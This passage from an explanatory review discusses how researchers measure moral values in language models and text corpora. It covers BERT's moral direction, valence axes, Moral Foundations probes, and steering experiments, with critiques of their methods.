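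Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared distributions of human and model judgements instead of averages. They took 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 replies from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One poster, who had two children, could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but didn't want to. The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people accept it and a model accepts it 90% of the time, the gap is 0.3.

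The best individual models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25. The models did well when people agreed, but the gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34 when people were almost evenly split. Some of that increase is expected, because a model that always sided with the majority would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. But siding with the majority leaves out minority views, and Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often gave one dominant answer to the most disputed dilemmas. Embeddings have a similar weakness with disputed beliefs.

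The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The researchers sorted the values in both groups' explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Since the people were all Reddit users, a wider sample might well have given a greater variety of reasons.

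### Can researchers correct for missing people?

One remedy is to train a separate model on each group's writing, as Friedman and colleagues did for countries. Napp (2023) also used embeddings from more than 70 countries to compare gender stereotypes. Separate models keep a small group's associations from disappearing into a large group's, but the researcher has to know who wrote each text, and *AboutMe* notes that web crawls contain little consistent information about authors. Each group also needs enough text. Friedman and colleagues had 310,000 tweets from Kosovo, compared with the 25 million they sampled from each of the largest countries. A national corpus can still hide the associations of minorities within the country.

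Another remedy is reweighting, which pollsters use when they reach too few young people and count each one they do reach more heavily. The weight for a group is

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

A corpus can be reweighted to match a country's population. If a group makes up 20% of the country but wrote 1% of the corpus, each of its documents counts 20 times, while those of over-represented groups count less than once. The population shares have to come from a census. Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who write have the same values as those who don't, which can't be checked from the text. The weights become absurd when a group's share of the corpus is very small. Raising African American Language from 0.007% to 7% of a collection would mean counting each document more than a thousand times, including song lyrics and company posts.

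Prompting is much easier, since a researcher can ask a model to answer for a particular population. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured the gap between a model's answer and the real distribution of answers. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced its gap from 0.343 to 0.270, while asking it to play such a person reduced it only to 0.313. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap fell by about 0.02 with either prompt. The gains were largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult.

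Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable because each model gave a single answer to each question. If a country splits evenly over a yes-or-no question, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5. Asking for percentages would be a fairer test. But a prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned about a population, and the model may have learned a stereotype. A prompt that describes a population wrongly is also likely to produce answers that repeat the mistake. When Arif and colleagues named a country and stated a false norm for it, the share of the models' free-form answers that matched the country's real customs fell by 32 to 47 percentage points.

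Calibration against surveys is the most convincing remedy, because it uses evidence from people who may never have written anything. The researcher scores the text of places where a survey also exists, then fits a rule such as

survey answer ≈ *a* + *b* × text score

and uses it to correct the scores elsewhere. Russo and colleagues did something related when they gave models lists of values drawn from people's own explanations of similar dilemmas. This improved the models' agreement with people by 64.3%, but it required thousands of human explanations to begin with.

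Researchers need to test a calibrated score on whole countries that they left out when fitting the rule, and even then the result may not apply to countries without surveys. Friedman and colleagues had survey answers for 55 of their 143 countries. If the other 88 have fewer people online, the relation between tweets and opinions could easily be different there. Calibrating to national averages also doesn't make the score accurate for minorities, so the survey has to report each group's answers separately and include enough people from each. With historical text, nobody can check whether a rule fitted to American surveys from 1977 also held in 1910.

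## Can one direction in a language model score right and wrong?

A word embedding gives "killing" the same vector in "killing time" and "killing people", so researchers who wanted to score actions needed vectors for whole phrases. Language models began to provide these in the late 2010s, and a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt soon used the models to look for representations of right and wrong. The group's best-known study used BERT, which is tiny by today's standards, but later work repeats the study's method and its main weakness.

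### The Moral Choice Machine

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers. To score an action, they put it into a question such as "Should I kill people?" and compared the question's vector with those of two opposite answers:

score = cos(*yes*, *question*) − cos(*no*, *question*)

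The researchers averaged the result over ten questions, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". The method uses the formula of the Word Embedding Association Test, with sentences in place of words. Killing time got a positive score and killing people a negative one. They also retrained the encoder on other texts, such as old books and the constitutions of 193 countries, and found that the scores changed with the text.

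### BERT's moral direction

The group's BERT study appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. It replaced the pairs of answers with a single direction, which Schramowski and colleagues found in five steps:

1. Choose 64 verbs, some positive ("smile", "thank"), some negative ("murder", "misinform") and some in between ("eat", "travel").
2. Put each verb into the ten questions, as in "Should I smile?"
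3. Compute a vector for each question with a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences, and average the ten vectors for each verb.
4. Find the first principal component of the 64 averages.
5. Project new phrases onto it.

The first principal component of a set of vectors *u* is the direction along which they are most spread out, meaning the *w* of length 1 for which the projections *u · w* have the largest variance. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with "kill" at (-3, 0), "love" at (3, 0), "travel" at (0, 1) and "drink" at (0, -1). The variance is 4.5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so the first component is the first axis, and it explains 4.5/5 = 90% of the variance. The calculation doesn't use any information about which verbs are good, so it finds a moral direction only if the chosen verbs differ morally more than they differ in any other way.

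In BERT, the first component explained only 25.64% of the variance, but sentence vectors also encode topic and grammar, and the next two components had almost no correlation with people's moral answers. The surveyed actions' scores on the first component had a correlation of 0.78 with the 29 students' answers and 0.79 with the 234 online participants' answers. Averaged GloVe vectors correlated only weakly with the students' answers, so moving from word embeddings to a language model clearly improved the match.

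Nearly every verb in the survey was also among the 64 that defined the direction. The survey therefore tested the direction on familiar verbs in new contexts, such as "kill mosquitoes", more than on new kinds of action. A second test used 966 pairs of statements that differ by a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The better statement scored higher in 84.16% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Hämmerl and colleagues later adapted this method to compare five languages.

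### Where the scores go wrong

The study's own table of examples includes some large errors.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having fun | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.7 |

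BERT scored helping old people lower than killing time, while both the students and the online participants placed it far above killing time. BERT also scored eating meat about the same as stealing and only slightly better than eating humans. The students split evenly over eating meat and about 90% of the online participants accepted it, so no single score could have matched both groups.

Across the table's 26 actions, BERT's scores correlate with the students' at about 0.90. The correlation is about -0.15 for the ten actions the students approved of and about 0.39 for the 15 they disapproved of. The examples are few and hand-picked, but they suggest that much of the agreement comes from telling good actions from bad ones. The direction was much worse at ranking actions within each group, a problem that a high overall correlation can also hide in word embeddings.

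People's answers are an imperfect standard too. Almost everyone said yes to "Should I have savings?", but having savings is prudent rather than virtuous. "Should I eat?" isn't a moral question for most people either. A direction that matched these answers perfectly would measure what people consider advisable, which includes more than moral approval.

### How much the choice of verbs contributes

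To check their selection, the researchers drew three random sets of 64 from the 1,000 most common English verbs and repeated the analysis. The resulting directions correlated with the students' answers at 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01. The set that produced the -0.01 correlation included "dwell", "telephone" and "knit".

The two moderate correlations are evidence that the difference between good and bad is among the largest differences in how BERT represents ordinary verbs, even when nobody selects the verbs to show it. The third correlation shows that researchers can't rely on this. The information about norms comes from BERT, but the choice of verbs helps determine whether the first component captures it. The researchers did not train BERT on moral judgements, but they did a small amount of moral labelling when they sorted verbs into good, bad and neutral.

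A different hand-picked set of Dos and Don'ts that shared no verbs with the original gave nearly the same direction (a correlation of 0.92). This is some evidence that the method is robust, but both sets came from the group's earlier work, so they could share a bias. For the Moral Choice Machine, Schramowski and colleagues took about 20,000 verbs and measured how much closer each was to a list of positive words than to a list of negative ones. The 50 verbs at each end of this ranking became the Dos and Don'ts. The positive and negative words came from psychologists' Implicit Association Tests, which the paper describes as using an "unspecific dimension of pleasure or favor".

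The verbs behind BERT's moral direction therefore derive from lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The positive verbs include "relax", "cuddle", "enjoy" and "dream", which describe things that are pleasant but not especially moral. The negative ones, such as "torture" and "bully", describe things that are both wrong and unpleasant. A direction between these two groups could measure moral approval, pleasantness or a mixture.

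### Filtering GPT-2

Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely candidates. The filter added each candidate to the text so far, scored the result with BERT, and removed candidates that brought the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five.

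The researchers tested it on 100,000 sentence openings, with ten continuations for each, and used an automatic tool to detect rude or disrespectful text. With the threshold at zero, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31% for toxic openings and from 29% to 7% for harmless ones. Both results were better than those of the other methods compared.

This is good evidence that the direction helps catch abuse, but weaker evidence that it measures morality, because insults are unpleasant as well as wrong. With a stricter threshold, the filtered text also became more cheerful. One prompt expressed 99 percent certainty that it was someone being an…. Unfiltered GPT-2 completed it with an obscenity, while the strictly filtered version completed it with "angel in my life".

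The researchers' warning against taking moral advice from BERT matters more for a filter than for a survey, because a filter removes text based on the scores. A threshold strict enough to remove talk of stealing might also remove a recipe for roast lamb.

### A direction for wellbeing

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) looked for a direction that was explicitly about pleasantness. The study was published with FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its data came from the wellbeing part of ETHICS, the collection that also supplied the 966 pairs in the BERT study. Each item is a pair of scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums. The correct answer is the scenario people judged more pleasant from the point of view of a typical American.

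The researchers tried two methods. In one, they computed a vector for each scenario separately and found the first principal component of all the vectors. In the other, they put both scenarios into a prompt, such as one calling *S* "more pleasant than" *T*, and swapped them to get a second prompt. They then subtracted one vector from the other:

*difference* = *h*(*S*, *T*) − *h*(*T*, *S*)

The subtraction removes whatever doesn't depend on the order of the scenarios, and the first principal component of the differences is the direction. Both methods used human labels only to determine which end of the component meant "more pleasant".

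With an embedding model from OpenAI, the best version of the paired method identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. The best result for separate scenarios was 68.4%. A large BERT model trained on all the labelled examples got 74.6%, so one unsupervised component did almost as well. But it still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, and 73.7% was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt. Prompts that helped one model hurt another, and larger models were not always better. Using 10 to 50 components instead of one often improved the results, which suggests that much of the relevant information lay outside the single direction.

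Freire and colleagues describe the direction as a reasonable utility function, meaning a rule that scores how good a situation is. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, so for them pleasantness is at least relevant to morality. But a utilitarian has to count everyone affected. If a thief enjoys a holiday paid for with stolen money, a score for how pleasant the holiday is doesn't count the harm to the victim.

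*Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) mixes pleasantness with rightness in its measure of fairness. Its fairness direction is a sum of differences between sentences, including "it was joyous" minus "it was sad" and "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful". Fair and unfair sentences separated clearly along this direction, but a lottery win might score as fair just because it is joyous.

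### A good–bad axis in newer models

Psychologists call pleasantness *valence*. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a model of emotion whose other two dimensions are how energetic and how dominant a feeling is.

Newer models have strong valence directions, and researchers can find them without moral examples. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that emotion directions in two open models matched people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.83 and 0.76. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used short stories about different emotions to look for a valence axis in 14 models. The axis closely matched human data in seven models, but three older small models had no detectable axis.

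These directions also affect what models do. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, subtracted average activations for passages about distress or dread from those for passages about contentment or relief. They then steered models along the resulting direction while the models processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". Later, with the steering off and the visible text identical, five of the seven models tended to choose a zone associated with positive steering and avoid one associated with negative steering. So a direction can influence a model's choices without having anything to do with right and wrong.

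In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found an even broader axis. They asked a chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The first principal component of its activations explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's answers at 0.89. Scores on this component correlated at 0.96 with scores on an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with scores on an axis for true and false statements about the order of the alphabet.

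Steering along the component changed how the model classified the mood of news headlines. It could also make the model defend falsehoods, for example by arguing that "ice" comes before "house" because *i* comes before *h*. All eight models in the study showed similar effects.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mixes what is good with what the model agrees with. Agreement is therefore a second source of confusion in measuring values, besides pleasantness. A model that opposes torture should agree with "torture is wrong", so that statement could score high on such an axis even though people condemn torture. Researchers can check for this by including questions in which "yes" means disapproval, such as "Is it wrong to lie?" In all ten questions of the Moral Choice Machine, "yes" meant approval.

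Other studies are evidence against a single moral scale. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) found two almost unrelated directions in each of three models. One tracks whether a text argues from rules or from consequences, and the other tracks whether its judgement is positive or negative. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) report separate directions for different moral concerns.

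### Moral approval or pleasantness?

Right actions are often pleasant to read about and wrong ones unpleasant, so most examples can't separate the two. The useful cases are right but unpleasant, or wrong but pleasant. Suppose a researcher scores four actions and gets these invented results:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sharing a cake with a neighbour: 0.8 | Nursing a dying neighbour all night: 0.1 |
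| Wrong | Enjoying a holiday on a neighbour's stolen savings: -0.1 | Beating a neighbour: -0.8 |

Anyone who tested only the cake and the beating would think the direction was excellent. But the right actions average 0.45 and the wrong ones -0.45, a difference of 0.9, while the pleasant actions average 0.35 and the unpleasant ones -0.35, a difference of 0.7. The direction measures pleasantness almost as much as it measures morality. With many actions, the researcher could have people rate each one for both qualities and fit

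score ≈ *a* + *b* × rightness + *c* × pleasantness

A direction for moral approval should have a large *b* and a *c* close to zero.

Another approach is to remove pleasantness from the direction. If *m* is the moral direction and *p* is a valence direction of length 1 built from morally neutral passages, the remainder is

*m*′ = *m* − (*m · p*)*p*

If projections onto *m*′ still rank actions roughly as people do, the original direction contained moral information beyond pleasantness. If they no longer do, the original direction probably represented mostly pleasantness.

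*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It examines whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and high prices. People's ratings of the grammar and morality of the same sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the ratings from a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of -3.77 on a scale from -10 to 10. Several large commercial models did not confuse grammar with morality, though in some of them morality affected price estimates.

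Morality distorted measures of grammar more than the reverse. Qwen's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 and were almost unaffected by grammar. In an OpenAI embedding model, projections onto a direction for good grammar correlated at only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings but at 0.68 with their moral ratings. A researcher could easily have used this direction to measure grammar and accidentally measured morality instead.

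To test whether pleasantness explained these results, the researchers wrote morally neutral scenes that ranged from sinking into a hot bath to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models that confused grammar with morality, grammar had an average correlation of 0.18 with pleasantness and 0.37 with morality. The results for prices were less clear, since pleasantness had a significant effect on price estimates in 8 of 19 models and a stronger effect than morality in Qwen2.5 7B.

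They also wrote scenes in which morality and pleasantness conflict. In one, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after an old man to return money he overpaid. In another, the trader has a wonderful morning and keeps the money. Qwen still confused morality with grammar and prices after the researchers controlled statistically for pleasantness, so it responds to something about right and wrong that pleasantness doesn't explain. But the scenes did not fully separate the two qualities. Their correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and to 0.67 in the price set. These figures are based on ratings by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than by people.

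Cho and colleagues ran these pleasantness tests on the models' written ratings, not on projections onto their moral direction. That direction predicted people's judgements of 464 moral scenarios and was unaffected by irrelevant qualities such as the size of animals, but neither result rules out that it measures pleasantness. Projecting the sentences about the two traders onto it would be a better test, and the same sentences could be used to test BERT.

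Models' moral judgements may also be more sensitive to emotion than people's. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative emotions to descriptions of everyday behaviour. Most models rated the behaviour as more acceptable when the emotions were positive and less acceptable when they were negative. Only one of four human raters showed the same full pattern. Four raters are too few to establish how most people respond, but the result is a reason to measure pleasantness separately when reading moral approval from a model.

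## What moral structure do features of large models show?

Even a moral direction unrelated to pleasantness would put every kind of wrong on one scale, whereas people distinguish between kinds of wrong. They may condemn a man who mocks a stranger and a man who sells his team's tactics to a rival about equally but for different reasons, and some would care much more about one than the other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Orion Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for such distinctions inside models. Both took their list of moral concerns from the same psychological theory.

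### Moral Foundations Theory and its rivals

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that moral judgements draw on a handful of innate concerns.

| Foundation | Group | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Laughing at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Copying a classmate's exam answers |
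| Liberty (a later addition) | Individualizing | Forbidding a partner to see friends |
| Loyalty | Binding | Selling a team's tactics to a rival |
| Authority | Binding | Shouting at a judge in court |
| Sanctity | Binding | Spitting on a grave |

The individualizing foundations protect individual people. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns* explains that the binding foundations work mainly at the level of the group. The theory predicts that concerns of the same kind go together, so a model with this structure should represent Care more like Fairness than like Authority.

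Psychologists disagree about whether people's own morality has this structure. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural work that found no single grouping of the foundations that held in every society. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that there is only one foundation, perceived harm. In their account, people condemn flag burning because they see a victim, perhaps the nation or its soldiers. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues instead derive morality from the problems of cooperation and list seven domains, including helping one's family, returning favours and deferring to superiors. Chen et al. (2025), who studied people watching films, describe four main dimensions, including vice, virtue and rebellion.

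A model could therefore fail to match Moral Foundations Theory and still match people.

### Looking for five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with their post-trained versions. They started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour that psychologists wrote in 2015. They used gpt-5-mini to expand these to about 200 sentences for each of five foundations, leaving out Liberty, and did the same for a control group of sentences about odd but harmless behaviour. PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023) gives the example of eating cereal with water instead of milk.

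For each foundation, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the control sentences from the average for the foundation's sentences, which gave a direction from bad manners to, for example, cruelty. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single confident label. If the Care direction works, posts about care should score higher on it than posts with no moral content.

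To measure the gap, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. They divided it by the standard deviation within the groups:

standardized distance = Wasserstein distance / standard deviation

When the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, this distance is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed some separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and Loyalty the hardest.

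These distances are small. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The separation can also be measured by AUC, the chance that a random post about the foundation scores higher along the direction than a random control post. The researchers report only that every combination exceeded 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, averaged 0.66.

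The researchers' method of choosing layers also makes the results look stronger. A model has dozens of layers, and for each combination they reported the one with the largest separation on the Reddit posts, ignoring layers where the direction pointed the wrong way. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers. It would be fairer to choose the layer using half of the posts and measure the separation on the other half. Base models plausibly contain some information about all five foundations, but a researcher couldn't rely on one of these directions to classify an individual post.

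Pleasantness is less of a problem here than it was for BERT's moral direction, because the control sentences also describe behaviour that people frown on. The researchers also scored the sentences with an emotional-tone tool and found no general negative tilt. This check is weak because the tool seems to react to the words more than to the events. It rated the loyalty sentences mildly positive, probably because they mention friends and teams.

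### Which foundations are neighbours?

The researchers also built directions between pairs of foundations and measured how well these separated the posts. The predicted grouping did not appear.

Sanctity stood apart in 12 of the 14 models, although the theory groups it with Loyalty and Authority. Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12 models, and only the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had it closer to Care, as predicted. Loyalty and Authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the distance between Loyalty and Authority was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between Sanctity and Authority.

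Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards compliance, which pushes Fairness, Loyalty and Authority together. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Loyalty and Authority were also close in the base models. A simpler possibility is that people write about loyalty and authority in the same settings, such as armies, offices and sports teams.

The paper's results don't support its conclusions that models separate morality into "irreducible" dimensions and that this favors pluralist theories over harm-based ones. Two foundations at a distance of 0.07 are hardly separate dimensions. Schein and Gray's claim that blasphemy and assault seem wrong for the same underlying reason is also compatible with people being able to tell them apart. A probe could surely learn to tell poisonings from stabbings, but that wouldn't show that the two involve different moral foundations. To test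 the harm account, researchers would need people's ratings of how harmful each act is, and would have to check whether the foundations still explain differences between activations after controlling for those ratings.

### What the features respond to

A direction built from 200 sentences may mix several concepts, so Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate them. They studied four models, most with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. For each foundation, they picked the ten features at each layer whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with the foundation's direction. Then they ran 50,000 web pages through the models, collected the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and asked GPT-5.1 to describe what the passages had in common. Five people checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

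Some features are very specific. In Llama, one Care feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering, such as a description of maggots eating a rabbit alive, and others respond to atrocities or school shootings. But the Authority features include one for job titles with the word "assistant" and one for management procedures. Another Authority feature is for answers in a polite, expert tone, and it responded to advice about clutter. A Fairness feature responds to discussions of how strong the evidence in medical studies is. One of the few Sanctity features responded to a text about drug metabolism.

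These features are recognisably related to the foundations, since an assistant professor has a place in a hierarchy, but a text can mention assistant professors without expressing any view on whether people should obey their superiors. GPT-5.1 identified no Loyalty features with confidence, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of web pages.

### Steering answers to a questionnaire

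To test whether the directions affect what models do, the researchers steered each model along them while it answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate moral statements from 1 to 5. They added or subtracted each direction at up to 20% of the activations' usual size. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction. Steering reduced accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

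This is good evidence that the directions have some influence on the answers, but the influence was often tiny. The paper reports how much a score changes per unit of steering, and the largest dose is 0.2 units. For Llama-3.1-8B the reported slopes are 0.41 in the base model and 1.42 after post-training, so the largest dose moves the score by about

0.2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.08 points and 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 points

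on a five-point scale. The researchers again chose the layer that responded best.

The count of 68 also covers only the matching foundation. If a direction made a model agree with more statements in general, it could raise the scores for all five foundations, and each would count as a success. This is a real risk, because Lu and colleagues' broad axis mixed goodness with agreement. A random direction of the same size would be a useful control.

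A second experiment partly addresses the problem. The researchers steered models from Authority towards Care and gave them a different questionnaire, about ten basic values, correcting for any tendency to rate everything high or low. The theory predicts more concern for other people's welfare and less for tradition and conformity. The changes went in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because some outcomes are averages of others, so the comparisons aren't independent. The theory also predicts that the steered models will describe themselves as more liberal, but in 10 of 14 cases they didn't.

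*The Straight and Narrow* (2026) combined similar moral vectors, which made a model better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Moral vectors are therefore useful to engineers whether or not they match anything in people.

### How post-training changes the foundations

The base models already had the foundations, but the developers' post-training changed how clearly the models separated them. After post-training, the distance for Care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the distance for Sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. All five distances fell in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34, and they barely changed in Llama-3.1-70B.

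The falls may be somewhat exaggerated, because Yu and colleagues measured both versions at the layer where the base model separated the foundation best. This choice tends to favor the base model, which makes the rises in Llama and Mistral more convincing. Llama's directions also became much more consistent. The share of layers where they pointed the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one.

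Steering showed a similar contrast between model families. Post-training made all four Qwen models two to four times harder to steer, but made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B easier to steer.

For anyone who wants to measure the values in human writing, this is a strong reason to use base models.

### Six probes in smaller models

Reblitz-Richardson studied three base models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. Each foundation, now including Liberty, had 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair contained one sentence with moral content and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 of the pairs to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. The trained probe's weights define the foundation's direction.

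The probes classified the remaining pairs almost perfectly, but that means little because each foundation had only 16 test sentences. The study focuses on the angles between the six directions. All six would point the same way, with pairwise cosines of 1, if the model had only a general detector for moral content, while the cosines would be near 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated topics.

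In the smallest model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, the average cosine between the directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so they were mostly different but had something in common. To find out whether any six concepts would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, grammar, topic and sentiment. Their average cosine was 0.013, or almost exactly a right angle.

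Another control shows that the choice of comparison sentences can inflate the similarity between directions. When six non-moral concepts were all compared with the same neutral sentences, instead of closely matched ones, their average cosine rose to 0.53 because each direction had the same thing subtracted from it. The directions that Yu and colleagues built against a single control group probably contain some of this artificial similarity, but their comparisons between pairs of foundations avoid it.

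The study doesn't show what the moral directions have in common. It could be moral relevance or emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. Sentiment was one of the non-moral concepts, but a single probe for it can't show whether six emotional concepts would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a set of emotional but non-moral concepts as the missing control, but did not test one.

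The common part appears early in training. Before training, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. The cosine reached 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then gradually fell to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the foundations became a little more distinct.

### A test that could not succeed

To look for the predicted grouping, Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine within the two groups with the average between them, then repeated the calculation for every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten:

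(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) / 2 = 10

The division by 2 is needed because swapping the two groups gives the same grouping. Even if the predicted grouping had ranked first, that would happen by chance 1 time in 10, so the test could never reach the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20. A null result from such a test is normally uninformative, but the rankings here are more useful, because in the smallest model the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth out of ten at any layer.

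In a more demanding test, Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to sort the 7-billion-parameter model's activations into clusters without labels, then checked whether the clusters matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.032, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A probe can find the foundations when a researcher supplies examples, but they are not among the main ways in which the model's activations differ. This isn't surprising, because the activations for a short sentence also reflect its people, setting and structure.

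### Where the two studies agree

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Can the foundations be told apart? | Yes, but weakly on Reddit posts | Yes, almost perfectly on matched sentences |
| Does the predicted grouping appear? | No | No evidence of it |
| Loyalty and Authority | Very close in all 14 models | The closest pair in a typical middle layer |
| Fairness | Closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of 14 models | Slightly closer to Authority in the same layer |
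| Sanctity | Apart from the others in 12 of 14 models | Clusters with Care in 10 of 16 layers |

The studies used different models, sentences and measures, so their agreement on the first four rows is fairly persuasive. They disagree mainly about Sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Sanctity goes with Care because both are about protecting something, whether people from harm or sacred things from degradation.

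The cosines suggest that a clustering algorithm, which has to put every item somewhere, may sometimes pair Care with Sanctity only because neither fits well with the rest. In the middle layer for which the paper prints all the cosines, Care and Sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations, at 0.23 and 0.24, while Loyalty and Authority have the highest, at 0.29. The cosine between Care and Sanctity is 0.23, about the same as their averages. If so, both studies found roughly the same structure, with concerns about rules and groups clustered together and cruelty and defilement at some distance from them. However, the averages differ by only a few hundredths and come from one layer of one small model.

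### Test items written by language models

Language models wrote most of the sentences used to find these directions. Yu and colleagues used gpt-5-mini to expand their vignettes, and Reblitz-Richardson used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate sentence pairs. A model asked for examples of disloyalty will tend to produce textbook cases. Another model trained on much the same web text may easily recognise these cases, and both may miss the ways people are actually disloyal.

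The instructions can also make the foundations look more distinct than they are. For sentences about emotional cruelty, the prompt for gpt-5-mini ruled out family, close friends and anyone in authority. A direction built from the results could therefore separate Care from Authority partly by whether a sentence mentions a boss. In real cases, the two foundations can overlap. A manager who humiliates a trainee is cruel and also abuses authority, but a procedure that keeps only clear examples of one foundation would probably exclude such a case.

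Both studies made some effort to address this. In Yu and colleagues' study, 39 people rated the original and generated vignettes as about equally wrong, at 3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale. These ratings show that the two sets are similar in severity, but not that they cover the same range of situations. The study's Reddit posts are a better check because people wrote and labelled them. Separation was much weaker on these posts than on Claude's sentences, where accuracy was near-perfect.

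Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six directions from 30 of the original human-written vignettes. These directions also had positive cosines with one another, but their cosines with the corresponding directions from Claude's sentences were only 0.07 to 0.21. A close match was unlikely because five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction. Still, two supposed measurements of the same concept in the same model were nearly at right angles, which is a reason for concern about using either.

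Using a theory's own categories also makes the reasoning circular. If a researcher sorts sentences into five groups and trains a probe for each, the probes will find five directions whether or not the groups mean anything. Sorting the same sentences by setting, such as a bus, an office or a party, would yield a direction for each setting. GPT-5.1 also received the definitions of the foundations before it described the features, though with instructions not to force a moral reading.

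Researchers could test these theories against each other. One group of people could sort several hundred real incidents by moral foundation, another could sort them by Curry's seven domains, and a third could rate how much harm each incident did. If one scheme best predicted which new incidents a model represents similarly, that would be some evidence that the scheme describes the model's structure.

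### From abstract values to events

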